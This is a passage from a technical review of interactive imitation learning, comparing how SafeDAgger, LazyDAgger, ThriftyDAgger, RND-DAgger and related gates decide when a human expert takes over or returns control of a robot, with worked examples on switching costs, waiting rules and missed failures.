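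Under LazyDAgger with equal limits, the expert takes over at the first state the classifier flags as unsafe, after 0.4 steps on average. She keeps control until the robot's proposals match her actions, so she intervenes once, for about 10.6 actions, including the one that confirms the difficulty is over. Compared with SafeDAgger, the number of switches falls from 5.2 to 2, the expert performs 3.6 more actions, and the robot acts alone on 0.4 unsafe steps instead of three. The physical experiment also had fewer switches, slightly more expert actions and many fewer failures. In practice, successive states look alike and the classifier's errors would come in runs, so SafeDAgger would probably switch less often than this calculation suggests.

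In the MuJoCo experiments, the exit limit was stricter than the entry limit, so hysteresis may have contributed to the reductions. But LazyDAgger also had a higher entry threshold than SafeDAgger, which reduces requests whatever the exit rule is.

A stricter exit rule by itself lengthens interventions, so it should increase the number of expert actions. Yet the cutoff latency on cheetah was zero, which means that LazyDAgger needed no more expert actions than SafeDAgger. The higher entry threshold is a likely reason, although a policy that learned faster would have the same effect.

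The comparison in the ThriftyDAgger paper has the same difficulty. For ring threading, Hoque and colleagues used an entry limit of 0.008 for SafeDAgger and 0.015 for LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger made 334 requests during training and LazyDAgger made 82, but corrective actions also fell, from 1,540 to 996. These results don't isolate the effect of using separate entry and exit limits, because almost doubling the entry limit also excludes many of the milder discrepancies that SafeDAgger would have flagged.

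The length of each intervention is a better guide to the effect of the exit rule. Interventions averaged 4.6 actions under SafeDAgger and 12.1 under LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger without its risk score requests help based on novelty but, like LazyDAgger, returns control based on the measured discrepancy, and its interventions averaged a similar 10.8 actions. Under HG-DAgger, where people chose when to stop, the average was 13.8. These results fit the explanation that measuring the discrepancy accounts for much of the difference between SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, but LazyDAgger's entry limit might also have selected harder states, which take longer to correct.

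Hoque and his co-authors also ran ablations, comparing LazyDAgger with versions that lacked some of its parts. These can show whether a part is useful in combination with the others, but they do not correct for the different entry thresholds in the comparison with SafeDAgger. A direct test would give every version the same entry limit and vary the exit test (predicted or measured) and the exit limit (equal to the entry limit or stricter) separately. One of the four resulting versions is SafeDAgger itself. All four would also need the same treatment of noise, since noise changes the training data and could improve the policy for reasons unrelated to switching.

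#### Later methods that kept the measurement

AIM, the method by Cai and colleagues that learns its warning score from corrections, has a test for returning control similar to the one LazyDAgger would have if its limits for taking and returning control were equal. The robot regains control when the squared distance between its proposed action and the expert's action is at most ε. AIM also uses ε to train its warning score, so it has no stricter limit for returning control.

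Cai and colleagues justify the test with earlier theoretical work showing that, for a small enough ε, the robot can learn a policy close to the expert's if the expert takes control whenever the discrepancy exceeds ε and returns it otherwise. A robot-gated system can satisfy only the condition for returning control, because it can measure the discrepancy when deciding whether the expert should leave but must predict it when deciding whether she should enter. The guarantee would not cover steps on which the robot is wrong and the gate does not detect this.

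Another weakness of the measured test is that it compares only one action at a time. Suppose the expert backs the gripper away from a jammed ring and begins a fresh approach. The robot would also move forward for the first few steps, so its actions closely match the expert's and control returns to it. It then reaches the same difficult spot and jams the ring again. A smaller β_R does not solve this, because the agreement on those steps may be almost exact. Hoque and colleagues call the one-step comparison a coarse test, so ThriftyDAgger also requires the estimated risk of failure to be low before the robot resumes.

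### The cost of choosing the thresholds

LazyDAgger requires the user to choose β_H, β_R and the amount of noise. Hoque and his co-authors tested its sensitivity over a grid of threshold values and acknowledge that tuning the thresholds requires rerunning the experiments. A run recorded with one setting can't simply be replayed with another, because the thresholds determine which states the expert corrects. Those corrections change the policy, and with it the states it visits and its requests for help.

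This makes tuning laborious when the expert is a person. Even three candidate values for each limit give nine combinations, each needing its own training run. In the ring-threading task, the expert performed about 1,000 corrective actions per run under LazyDAgger, so testing nine combinations would take roughly 9,000. Repeating each run to average out chance, or trying several noise levels, would multiply the total. A method that reduces the expert's work during training can easily lose that advantage if its thresholds need such a search for every task.

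β_R can be partly tuned without full training runs. An expert can complete a few episodes while the policy proposes actions in the background, and the system can record the discrepancy between their actions at every step. For any candidate β_R, the recording shows how soon after a given moment control would have returned to the robot, which indicates how long interventions are likely to last. It doesn't show whether the robot would have succeeded after resuming.

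Such a recording would also show how much the expert's own actions vary, which sets a practical lower limit on β_R. Suppose a person's steering in a given state varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot has learned that average perfectly. If the exit limit on the distance between their actions is 0.05, the two will be within it on about 38% of steps, and the expert will keep control for an average of 2.6 steps even though the robot has nothing left to learn. If the limit is 0.01, they will be within it on only 8% of steps, and the expert will keep control for about 13. Agreement is rarer still when actions have several components that must all agree at once. Experiments with a programmed expert that always gives the same action in the same state can't reveal this problem, so an exit limit that worked in the locomotion tasks might be too strict for a person.

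*AutoIntervene* (2026) describes how to use data to derive separate thresholds for taking and returning control. Its gate uses one score for how well stored expert data support what the robot sees, and another for the risk of the robot's proposed action. Each score has one threshold for when the policy is in control and another for when a human operator is. While the operator steers, the system keeps evaluating the policy in the background, as LazyDAgger does. The gate switches control only after several evaluations in a row agree.

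Before each round of deployment, the system scores a fixed set of successful expert recordings that it did not use for training, once under the conditions for policy control and once under those for operator control. The user chooses what share of the scores to reject in each case. For example, with 1,000 calibration scores, a user might reject the worst 20 while the policy is in control and the worst 200 while the operator is. The robot would then give up control only in an unusually bad state, but would have to reach a clearly better one to regain it. This produces the same kind of gap as β_H and β_R, but defines it by shares of the scores, which keep their meaning when the scores change from one round to the next.

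The user must still choose four rates instead of LazyDAgger's two limits, but recalibrating for a new policy does not require more expert actions. As with TimelyDAgger's calibration, the rates may not hold in states unlike the recorded ones. Here, the mismatch could affect both taking and returning control, making interventions longer as well as more frequent.

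## Switching costs, waiting rules and minimum intervention lengths

Hoque et al. chose LazyDAgger's two limits by trial, so the gap between them suited their tasks. The switching cost of a handover explains why the two limits should differ and by how much.

### Why a cost per switch leads to two thresholds

Let V_R be the expected total cost from now until the task ends if the robot currently has control, and V_H the same total if the expert has control. Both totals include the robot's mistakes, the expert's time and any later handovers, and assume optimal decisions about control from now on. Switching to the expert costs c_in and switching back costs c_out.

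If the robot has control, one option is to pay c_in and let the expert take over, after which the expected cost is V_H. The best decision can't be worse than this option, so V_R is at most V_H + c_in. If the expert has control, the same reasoning shows that V_H is at most V_R + c_out. Therefore

−c_out ≤ V_R − V_H ≤ c_in.

A takeover is optimal only at the top of this range, where V_R = V_H + c_in, and returning control is optimal only at the bottom, where V_H = V_R + c_out. Between these points, the switching cost would exceed the savings, so whoever has control should keep it. The range is c_in + c_out wide, so without switching costs it would shrink to a single point and one threshold would work in both directions.

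For example, suppose the warning score is an estimate q of the robot's probability of success. A failed attempt loses 200 seconds, and the expert can always finish the task in 30 seconds. Taking over adds 20 seconds and handing back adds 10. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that control will switch at most once more. The table gives the times in seconds.

| q | Robot finishes | Expert finishes | V_R | V_H | V_R − V_H | Best decision |
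|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | −10 | Expert hands back |
| 0.88 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 30 | −6 | No switch |
| 0.80 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 | No switch |
| 0.70 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Expert takes over |

The expert should take over when q falls below 0.75 and hand control back when it rises above 0.90. Without switching costs, both thresholds would be 0.85. If both switching costs doubled, the thresholds would move to 0.65 and 0.95.

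*Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that uses two thresholds on a calibrated probability of success. When the probability falls below τ, a software agent built on GPT-6 Astra takes over. The robot's policy resumes once its next proposed actions score at least τ_back, which is no lower than τ. The paper presents τ as a way to trade off agent calls against task success. A user who knew the costs could instead calculate both thresholds from them.

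Economists reached the same result for firms that pay to enter or leave a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm whose output price follows a random walk. The firm enters at one price, leaves at a lower one, and makes no change in between. It waits to enter until the price is above the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, because the price may fall after it has paid. Dixit found significant hysteresis even with small entry and exit costs, which suggests that a gate may need a gap between its two thresholds even when handovers are fairly quick.

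*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, another economics paper, shows for a broader class of price processes that the band tends to widen as these costs rise. The effect of greater volatility depends on the process, so an erratic warning score is not by itself a reason to widen the gap. The length of a difficulty also matters. In the robot example, a takeover followed by a return takes 30 seconds. To make up for this, the expert has to save 3 seconds per step if difficulties last ten steps on average, and 15 seconds per step if they last two.

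An expert may also fail to take over when asked. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes the probability that a person's attempt to take control succeeds when it compares future costs. If a failed attempt has the same switching cost as a successful one, the gap in future cost must exceed the switching cost divided by that probability. With a 20-second switching cost and an 80% chance of success, the gap must exceed 25 seconds, which lowers the entry threshold in the example from 0.75 to 0.725.

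### Learning a switching policy from experience

Calculating V_R and V_H requires knowing how the robot and the expert behave in every state and how the world responds. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns both while assigning control. Its objective adds up three costs at each step: the cost of what happens in the environment, a cost for whoever has control, and a cost for changing who has it. The decision depends on the current state and on who had control at the previous step, because the previous controller determines whether a choice involves a switch.

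Balazadeh and colleagues model each time step as two layers, which together form a 2-layer Markov decision process. In the first layer, the switching policy chooses the robot or the expert, and whichever is chosen picks an action according to its own policy. In the second, the environment moves to a new state in response to that action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would merge the layers and learn only how often giving the expert control leads from one state to another. Keeping the layers separate allows each observed action to be used to learn how the environment responds, whether the robot or the expert took it.

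The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, counts how often each agent takes each action in each state and how often each action leads to each next state. From these counts it calculates ranges of plausible probabilities, which narrow as data accumulate. Before every episode, it finds the switching policy with the lowest expected cost under the most favourable probabilities in those ranges. This optimism makes it try options it knows little about. If an option turns out badly, the ranges narrow and the algorithm stops choosing it.

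Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret (the total extra cost compared with the best switching policy) grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. The bound on average regret per step shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of steps quadruples. For a single pair of agents, the bound is a little weaker than that of UCRL2, the standard algorithm they compare against. Their method has the advantage when many pairs share an environment, such as a fleet of cars with different drivers, because every pair contributes to the same estimates of how the environment behaves.

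They tested the algorithm in a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The cost was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine driver had trained without traffic. The simulated human was a program that steered towards the cell it estimated to have the lowest cost, with random errors in its estimates. The algorithm learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and to switch to the simulated human in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 episodes of ten steps, its regret was comparable to UCRL2's and levelled off, while the regret of either driver alone kept growing at a constant rate. With ten different simulated humans and shared estimates, it did considerably better than UCRL2.

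These experiments show little about the effect of the switching cost. Balazadeh and colleagues tested one setting with a switching cost of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2 per step of human control, and another with both costs at zero. The human took over more often in heavy traffic when both were zero, but since both costs changed together, the effect of each is unclear. A switching cost of 0.1 is also very low. Avoiding a single patch of grass would offset the cost of switching to the human and back ten times, whereas an expert who has to walk across a room may lose more time in a handover than she saves. Their other test environment, RiverSwim, had no switching cost.

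The theory also assumes that each agent's behaviour is fixed, which is false for a robot that retrains on the expert's corrections. A person may perform worse just after taking over. The theory can account for this on the first step, because each agent's modelled behaviour can depend on who had control before, but modelling someone who needs ten steps to adjust would require a larger state. The experiments used a small set of discrete states and about 200,000 steps, far more than a person could supply for a robot with cameras.

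### Waiting for several warnings in a row

Most gates use simple rules that have a similar effect to a switching cost without estimating future costs. Under one rule, the gate switches control only after several evaluations in a row agree. *AutoIntervene* applies this rule in both directions, along with the separate thresholds already described.

Its policy proposes blocks of actions. The gate searches the training recordings for moments that looked similar to the current one and compares the next 40 proposed steps with the actions recorded there. The risk score is the proposed block's average distance from the three closest recorded blocks, and the support score measures how closely the camera views at those moments match the current ones. With two arms, the gate uses the worse-matched arm, so it doesn't overlook a poor match for one arm when the other matches well.

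While the policy is in control, the gate searches only a stretch of each chosen recording that moves forward with the task, because similar views can occur at different stages and call for different actions. If the robot repeats a failed grasp until all these stretches run out, the gate counts this as a rejection even if the scores look acceptable. While the operator is in control, the gate searches all the recordings, because the correction may have moved the task to a different stage.

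A proposal must pass both tests. On each test, the thresholds reject the worst 5% of calibration scores under policy control and the worst 30% under operator control. The calibration set has only six demonstrations per task. On those demonstrations, the combined rejection rate should be between 5% and 10% under policy control and between 30% and 60% under operator control. As with ThriftyDAgger's two scores, the exact rate depends on how much the tests' rejections overlap. Control switches to the operator only after two rejections in a row, and back to the policy only after two acceptances in a row.

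The two-in-a-row rule covers a different length of time in each direction. The gate evaluates the policy five times a second while the policy has control and 30 times a second while the operator does, so consecutive evaluations are 0.2 seconds apart in the first case and about 0.03 seconds apart in the second. The strict exit test does not necessarily keep the operator in control for long. If each evaluation passed independently with 40% probability, two passes in a row would take about nine evaluations on average, or 0.3 seconds. In practice, consecutive evaluations are similar, so the wait varies more.

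The gate also averages the risk score over its last five evaluations since control last switched, which smooths out brief spikes but delays the response to real ones. If the risk jumps from 1 to 4 and stays there, the average over the next four evaluations is 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4. With a threshold of 2.5, the second rejection in a row comes on the fourth evaluation, 0.6 seconds and 18 robot actions after the jump. The support score is not averaged, so the gate can respond after 0.2 seconds if the scene suddenly looks unfamiliar.

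#### How a waiting rule can hide a failure

The seven scores used to illustrate LazyDAgger were 0.4, 0.6, 0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5 and immediate switching, they cause three requests. If the gate requires two scores in a row above 0.5, they cause none, because each score above the threshold is followed by one below it. This is good if the variation is camera noise. But the same pattern would appear if a gripper kept slipping off an object and recovering, and then the rule would suppress every request while the robot failed.

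A less brittle rule requests help when two of the last three scores exceed the threshold. On this trace, it makes a request at the fourth step, two steps after the first warning. A rule that averages the last three scores makes its request at the same step, since the average of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.55 is 0.53. LazyDAgger's gap between thresholds avoids this delay because the expert still takes over at the first warning, and only the return to the robot becomes harder.

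The trade-off is easy to calculate if evaluations are independent. Suppose the score exceeds the threshold on 70% of evaluations when the robot is failing and on 5% when it isn't.

| Scores required in a row | Average evaluations until a request, robot failing | Average evaluations until a needless request, robot not failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 420 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 8,420 |

Requiring two scores in a row reduces needless requests by much less than the 21-fold drop in the table, because real scores cluster, as the results for Diff-DAgger showed. It also delays necessary requests by about two evaluations. This delay matters most in tasks where damage happens quickly. A gripper can hover over the wrong spot for half a second without harm, but the same delay matters if it is about to knock over a glass.

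### A minimum length for each intervention

Waiting rules can also apply only to the return of control. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, by Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), introduces RND-DAgger, which requests the expert in unfamiliar states. It uses two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on the states in the training data. The second network is accurate on similar states and inaccurate elsewhere, so its error serves as the warning score. The threshold is twice the average error on the training data, recalculated before each round, and is the same for handing control to the expert and for returning it.

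Biré and colleagues found that using this score alone led to frequent, very short demonstrations, so they added a "minimal expert time", W. Despite its name, W is the number of consecutive steps that must score below the threshold before the robot regains control, and one unfamiliar state restarts the count. On the trace above, with W = 2, the expert takes over at the second step and still has control when the trace ends, because the score never stays below 0.5 for two steps. Alternating scores can therefore keep the expert in control indefinitely, just as they can prevent a gate from ever triggering a takeover.

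They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with a program serving as the expert in each: a racing game, a running two-legged cheetah and navigation through a 3D maze. The best W was 30 steps in the racing game, about three seconds of play, and five steps in the other two. They also added the same waiting rule to LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. The table shows the number of requests during training, averaged over eight runs.

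| Method | Racing game | Cheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 3,437 | 312 | 1,238 |
| LazyDAgger with waiting rule | 759 | 78 | 876 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,785 | 1,452 | 2,871 |
| EnsembleDAgger with waiting rule | 77 | 315 | 2,034 |
| RND-DAgger without waiting rule | – | 1,985 | – |
| RND-DAgger | 368 | 708 | 1,214 |

The waiting rule reduced requests for every method, and on the cheetah task it cut RND-DAgger's by 64%. The policy's final score there was 2,490 with the rule and 2,432 without it, a small difference given how much the runs varied. RND-DAgger's low count in the racing game is therefore weak evidence that the novelty score itself reduces requests, since EnsembleDAgger made even fewer with the same rule.

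Those very low counts are partly misleading. LazyDAgger with the waiting rule made only 78 requests on the cheetah task because, after the first request in each episode, the expert never gave up control. The policy also learned poorly for much of the training. Biré and colleagues blame combining two mechanisms that both delay the return of control. EnsembleDAgger had the same problem in the racing game, although its final success rate hardly fell.

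A human expert would make this worse. In the earlier example of a person whose steering varies, the robot's proposal was within the exit limit on only 38% of steps. If the gate required five such steps in a row, she would keep control for about 200 steps on average instead of 2.6. RND-DAgger avoids this problem because its score depends on the state and not on the expert's action. But the robot can't always handle a familiar state, so W consecutive familiar steps are weaker evidence that it is ready to take over than they seem.

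#### What the extra steps cost

Under RND-DAgger, control returns to the learner only after W steps in states the gate has rated familiar. In the racing game, W was 30. If all 368 interventions ended with a return of control, these steps made up about 11,000 of the 16,664 for which the method needed the expert, or two thirds. With W set to five, the share was 30% on the cheetah task and 38% on the maze task.

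These steps may still be useful, since the expert may be finishing a recovery that began in unfamiliar states. *AutoIntervene* argues that a long tail of them dilutes the training data with situations the policy already handles. RND-DAgger's cheetah results don't show such a loss, but its W was short there.

Biré and colleagues also include the last few states in the input to the warning score, because a car close to a wall is in trouble only if it has been heading towards it. Ten past states worked best in the racing game, two in the maze and none on the cheetah task, where adding history lowered the number of requests but also the policy's final score. History lets the gate detect a developing problem at once instead of waiting for more warnings, but the network has more to learn from the same data.

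Biré and colleagues also ran the racing game experiment with a human expert. RND-DAgger's policy performed about as well as HG-DAgger's after a similar number of demonstrations, and the expert spent less time at the screen because the game could run faster while the policy was driving. However, the expert had to take control as soon as the gate signalled. The researchers acknowledge that this may be impossible or dangerous in a fast task and suggest predicting the need for help in advance.

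#### Choosing the waiting time from the switching cost

Biré and colleagues chose the W that gave the best final performance, without accounting for how long a handover takes a person. W could instead be based on the switching cost. When the score first drops, nobody knows how many steps the robot could manage before the next difficulty. If the expert stays in control, she has to steer for all of those steps. If she hands control back, she has to go through both the return and the next takeover. If those two handovers together take her as long as 50 steps of steering, for example, the gate could set W to 50.

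If the next difficulty arrives within 50 steps, the expert is still in control and has avoided two switches. If it arrives later, she has spent 50 steps waiting and 50 switching, twice as long as an immediate return would have taken. With W equal to the round-trip switching time, she never spends more than twice as long as she would have under the best choice in hindsight, however the difficulties are spaced. A shorter wait can exceed that limit when difficulties come close together, and a longer wait can exceed it when they are rare. This counts only the expert's time and assumes that the robot doesn't fail during the easy stretches.

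By this rule, three seconds was about right in the racing game for a player who could pick up and put down the controls in that time. Someone who needed a minute to do both would stay in control for a minute after each difficulty, which in a short task usually means until the end.

### Letting the expert finish the episode

TimelyDAgger and Reward-DAgger leave the expert in control until the episode ends. This amounts to assuming that handing control back to the robot isn't worth the time, which is sometimes correct. In the first example, handing back took 10 seconds and the expert needed 30 seconds to finish. If she had only 10 seconds of work left, handing back would save no time even if the robot were certain to succeed. If handing back took 30 seconds, she should always finish the task herself.

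The rule is most wasteful when the difficulty comes early in a long task, as it probably did in TimelyDAgger's test with the moved drawer handle. A short fixed intervention, like the four steps in AGSA, may end too early and return control to the robot halfway through a recovery. Some tasks have natural points for returning control, such as when the robot has a firm grip on an object. An exit rule could wait for the next such point so that the robot doesn't resume in the middle of a movement that the expert had planned differently.

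## How many failures go unnoticed when requests become rarer

The rule for returning control determines how long the expert stays, but the entry threshold determines which difficulties she is asked to correct. Raising the threshold removes needless requests but also lets more failures go unnoticed. The better the warning score, the fewer additional failures are missed for each needless request removed. If every state that needs the expert scored higher than every state that doesn't, a threshold between the two groups would avoid both errors. If the scores were random, halving the requests would also halve the number of failures caught.

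Real scores fall in between. Suppose a robot passes through 1,000 states, 50 of which need the expert. For simplicity, assume that each of the 50 is a separate difficulty, and that the expert resolves it if the gate requests her but the robot fails otherwise. Each request takes 30 seconds of her time. Each failure uses up 10 minutes, perhaps because someone has to clear up and restart the task.

| Entry threshold | Requests | Needless requests | Missed failures | Total cost (minutes) |
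|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 360 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 48 | 15 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 235 | 190 | 5 | 168 |
| 0.3 | 490 | 441 | 1 | 255 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about two needless requests for each extra failure caught. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds about 14 for each, and lowering it further to 0.3 adds about 63.

### When a request is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if nobody helps, R the cost of a request and F the cost of a failure. Letting the robot continue costs pF on average and requesting the expert costs R, so a request is worthwhile when

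p > R / F.

If a request takes 30 seconds and an unnoticed failure takes 10 minutes, requests save time when more than 30/600, or 5%, of the states need the expert. In the example, 10 of the 152 states that score between 0.5 and 0.7 need her (6.6%), but only 4 of the 255 that score between 0.3 and 0.5 do (1.6%). The best threshold is therefore 0.5, which also has the lowest total time in the table. The same rule applies to the earlier example that included switching time. A takeover there took 50 seconds of the expert's time in all and a failed attempt took 200, so she took over at a failure probability of 25%.

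R has to include the handovers and the time spent steering. If an intervention takes two minutes in total, the limit rises from 5% to 20%. If 2% of the expert's takeovers still end in failure, a request takes R + 0.02F on average, which raises the original 5% limit to 7%. During training, each correction also improves the policy, which is a reason to request help at a lower probability of failure than after deployment.

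The rule compares requesting help now with never requesting it. If the robot can still ask later, it may do better to wait for a clearer sign of trouble, in which case the best threshold is above R/F. For example, the robot can reasonably wait while its gripper hovers over the wrong spot, but not while it is tipping a glass.

The score also has to be a probability. ThriftyDAgger's risk score estimates a probability, but novelty and action discrepancy don't, so a user would need recorded attempts to find out how often the robot fails at each level of those scores. Checking a small probability takes a lot of data. If the true failure rate is 5%, 200 separate states could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 failures, which is a measured rate of 2% to 8%.

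### The price implied by a budget

A user can set a request budget without estimating how much time a failure loses, but the budget implies an estimate. In the example, a budget of 2% allows 20 requests and puts the threshold at 0.9. The gate makes no request in the 63 states that score between 0.7 and 0.9, although 20 of them need the expert. Requests in all 63 would take the expert 31.5 minutes and prevent 20 failures. Skipping them saves time only if each failure loses less than about 95 seconds, and this user estimates the loss at 10 minutes.

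The time lost per failure that a budget implies changes as the robot learns. If only two of those 63 states still need the expert after more training, the same budget implies that a failure loses less than about 16 minutes. A tolerated error rate also implies a limit on the time lost. Allowing 30% of failures to go unnoticed puts the threshold at 0.7, which is sensible only if a failure loses less than about seven and a half minutes.

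A budget is still appropriate when the expert's time has a hard limit. If she can answer only 20 requests, answering one means giving up the chance to prevent a failure with another. The 20 requests are then best used in the states where failure is most likely, which a quantile of a good risk score selects.

Many failures are missed when the budget is far below the number of requests needed. Suppose a fleet of robots takes 10,000 steps in a shift, with a budget of 1%, or 100 requests. On a shift with unfamiliar objects, 300 steps need the expert, each for a separate reason. Even with a perfect score, at least 200 of those steps get no request. Using the times given above, the 100 requests take 50 minutes and 200 missed failures take 2,000 minutes across the fleet. Requesting help at all 300 steps would have taken 150 minutes.

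On another shift, the robots could manage every step alone. A quantile rule that sets its threshold from that shift's scores still flags 100 steps, and the expert spends 50 minutes answering requests that prevent no failures. Treating the budget as a maximum could remove these requests if the score shows when no help is needed, but it would not reduce the 200 missed failures on the bad shift.

Both shifts are extreme cases. High scores tend to come in runs, so one request may cover many of the 300 steps. ThriftyDAgger's request rate would also rise on the bad shift and fall on the good one, because its thresholds also depend on scores from earlier shifts. But as it stores the new scores, the rate drifts back towards the budget whether or not the need for help has changed.

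### Evidence from ThriftyDAgger's peg insertion test

In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues tested each trained policy on peg insertion, first alone and then with the gate active and a person available. With the person available, SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and made 4.00 requests per success. LazyDAgger succeeded in 11 of 20 with 1.73 requests per success, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 with 1.35.

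| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Requests per successful attempt | Requests in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 4.00 | 81 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 1.73 | 30 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk score | 49 | 18 | 1.39 | 30 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty score | 49 | 12 | 0.33 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 1.35 | 27 |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 57 | 20 | 1.15 | 23 |

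LazyDAgger made fewer requests than SafeDAgger and had more failures, but ThriftyDAgger made fewer requests than either and never failed. The number of requests alone therefore doesn't predict how many failures a gate will miss.

The success rate with help depends on both the policy and the gate, so comparing it with the policy's success rate without help gives a rough idea of how many failures the gate caught. LazyDAgger's policy failed 52 of 100 attempts without help, so about 10 failures would be expected in 20 attempts, and it still failed nine with a person available. SafeDAgger's policy would be expected to fail about 15 of 20 without help, and it failed three with a person available. Under HG-DAgger, the person rescued every attempt, which suggests that LazyDAgger's failures came mostly from missed requests or from returning control too early.

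The counts from successful attempts exclude the failures. LazyDAgger made about 11 of its 30 requests in the nine attempts that failed, or 1.2 per attempt. Each of those attempts ran to the 175-step limit, and the expert was in control for only about 17 steps.

The policies from LazyDAgger and from ThriftyDAgger without its risk score performed almost equally well alone, and both gates made 30 requests in 20 attempts. Yet LazyDAgger failed nine times and the other method twice. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. Novelty was probably a better indicator than predicted discrepancy of where the robot needed help, although the two policies had also learned from different corrections. The risk score on its own did poorly. It produced only 12 requests, and the robot failed eight attempts, compared with about 10 expected without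 any help.

ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts with help, but it probably made many needless requests. An average of 1.35 requests with a standard deviation of 0.66 implies that at least 18 of the 20 attempts contained one. The policy completed 73 of 100 attempts alone, so about 15 of the 20 would have succeeded without help, and roughly a dozen of those were interrupted needlessly. The balance was better on the physical cable-routing task, where the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. The reported average and standard deviation imply that the six requests there fell in four attempts.

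Twenty attempts are too few to show that a gate catches every failure. A gate that let one attempt in seven fail would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, and the gap between ThriftyDAgger's 20 successes and SafeDAgger's 17 could easily be chance.

LazyDAgger's entry limit was also almost twice SafeDAgger's (0.015 against 0.008), so its extra failures may come from the higher limit rather than its longer interventions.

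### Block stacking and fabric folding

Hoque and colleagues did not separately test block stacking with expert help. The closest measure is the success rate during training, when the gate was active and the expert was available.

| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes during training | Requests during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3 | 27 of 68 (40%) | 574 |
| LazyDAgger | 40 | 36 of 75 (48%) | 85 |
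| ThriftyDAgger without risk score | 31 | 47 of 79 (59%) | 109 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty score | 8 | 23 of 69 (33%) | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 52 | 111 of 120 (93%) | 153 |
| HG-DAgger | 56 | 124 of 125 (99%) | 201 |

SafeDAgger made almost seven times as many requests as LazyDAgger and still failed more often. Its interventions lasted about five steps on average, so the expert may have had to hand back control before the robot was past the difficulty. Among the other automatic gates, those that made more requests succeeded more often, but the length of the interventions also matters. The expert performed 42% of the steps under ThriftyDAgger, and an expert who does that much of the task prevents many failures that no score had predicted. A high success rate with help is therefore only indirect evidence that the gate recognises when the robot needs help.

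The physical fabric-folding experiment in the LazyDAgger paper separates these effects better, because SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used the same trained policy and neither learned during the test. Hoque and colleagues attributed both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight to missed requests. SafeDAgger's other five failed attempts reached the 15-action limit.

LazyDAgger switched control less often without a visible rise in missed requests, which occurred in two of ten attempts, compared with three. Hoque and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the shared criterion for requesting help. Requests can become rarer because each intervention resolves more of the problem, and this need not cause more failures to go unnoticed. Raising the entry threshold is a different change. In this experiment, the longer interventions eliminated time-outs, and every remaining failure was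 one the classifier had missed.

The LazyDAgger paper also reports training runs with nine combinations of entry and exit limits on each of the three simulated locomotion tasks. Rewards were fairly stable at low entry limits but could drop at high ones because the gate requested too few corrections. The expert's workload changed little over most of the range and jumped at the lowest limit, 0.0005. The test attempts had no expert, so these results measure how well the robot learned and don't count missed failures.

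### Failure monitors under different thresholds

Studies of runtime failure monitors address this question more directly. They use recordings of unassisted attempts, as Li and colleagues did with Reward-DAgger, so researchers can apply any threshold to the same failures.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts. Its most consistent score uses a network trained to turn the robot's camera features and joint positions into random noise. Unfamiliar observations produce values unusually far from zero. The threshold varies during the task because a score that is normal during a grasp may indicate a problem during a simple movement. Conformal calibration on successful attempts sets the threshold for a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%.

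The best score in each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Balanced accuracy, which Li and colleagues also used for their gate, is the average of two shares: failed attempts classified correctly and successful attempts classified correctly. If exactly 5% of successful attempts triggered a warning, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the monitor missed 43% of failures. These averages use the best score for each case, chosen after the fact, so a user who has to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

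Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide for setting the threshold. Suppose the robot fails 10 of every 100 attempts, and as before, each request takes 30 seconds and each missed failure takes 10 minutes. A strict threshold that catches 57% of failures and flags 5% of successes results in about 10 requests and 4.3 missed failures, which take 48 minutes in total. A looser one that catches 90% of failures and flags 40% of successes has a slightly lower balanced accuracy (75% instead of 76%), but its 45 requests and one missed failure take only 32.5 minutes. Requesting the expert in every attempt would take 50 minutes, so the strict threshold is hardly better than always asking.

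False alarms can be far more common than the chosen 5% when conditions differ from the calibration data. In one physical test, the robot had to fold a towel that started crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green cloth instead of the usual white or grey one. With thresholds from the familiar conditions, most scores performed worse, and some flagged almost every attempt, including the successful ones. The robot still folded the crumpled towel in 58% of attempts, so a gate with such a threshold would have interrupted many that needed no help. Xu and colleagues respond that successful attempts in these conditions were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. When they moved a simulated camera by 10 cm, the original thresholds still worked well.

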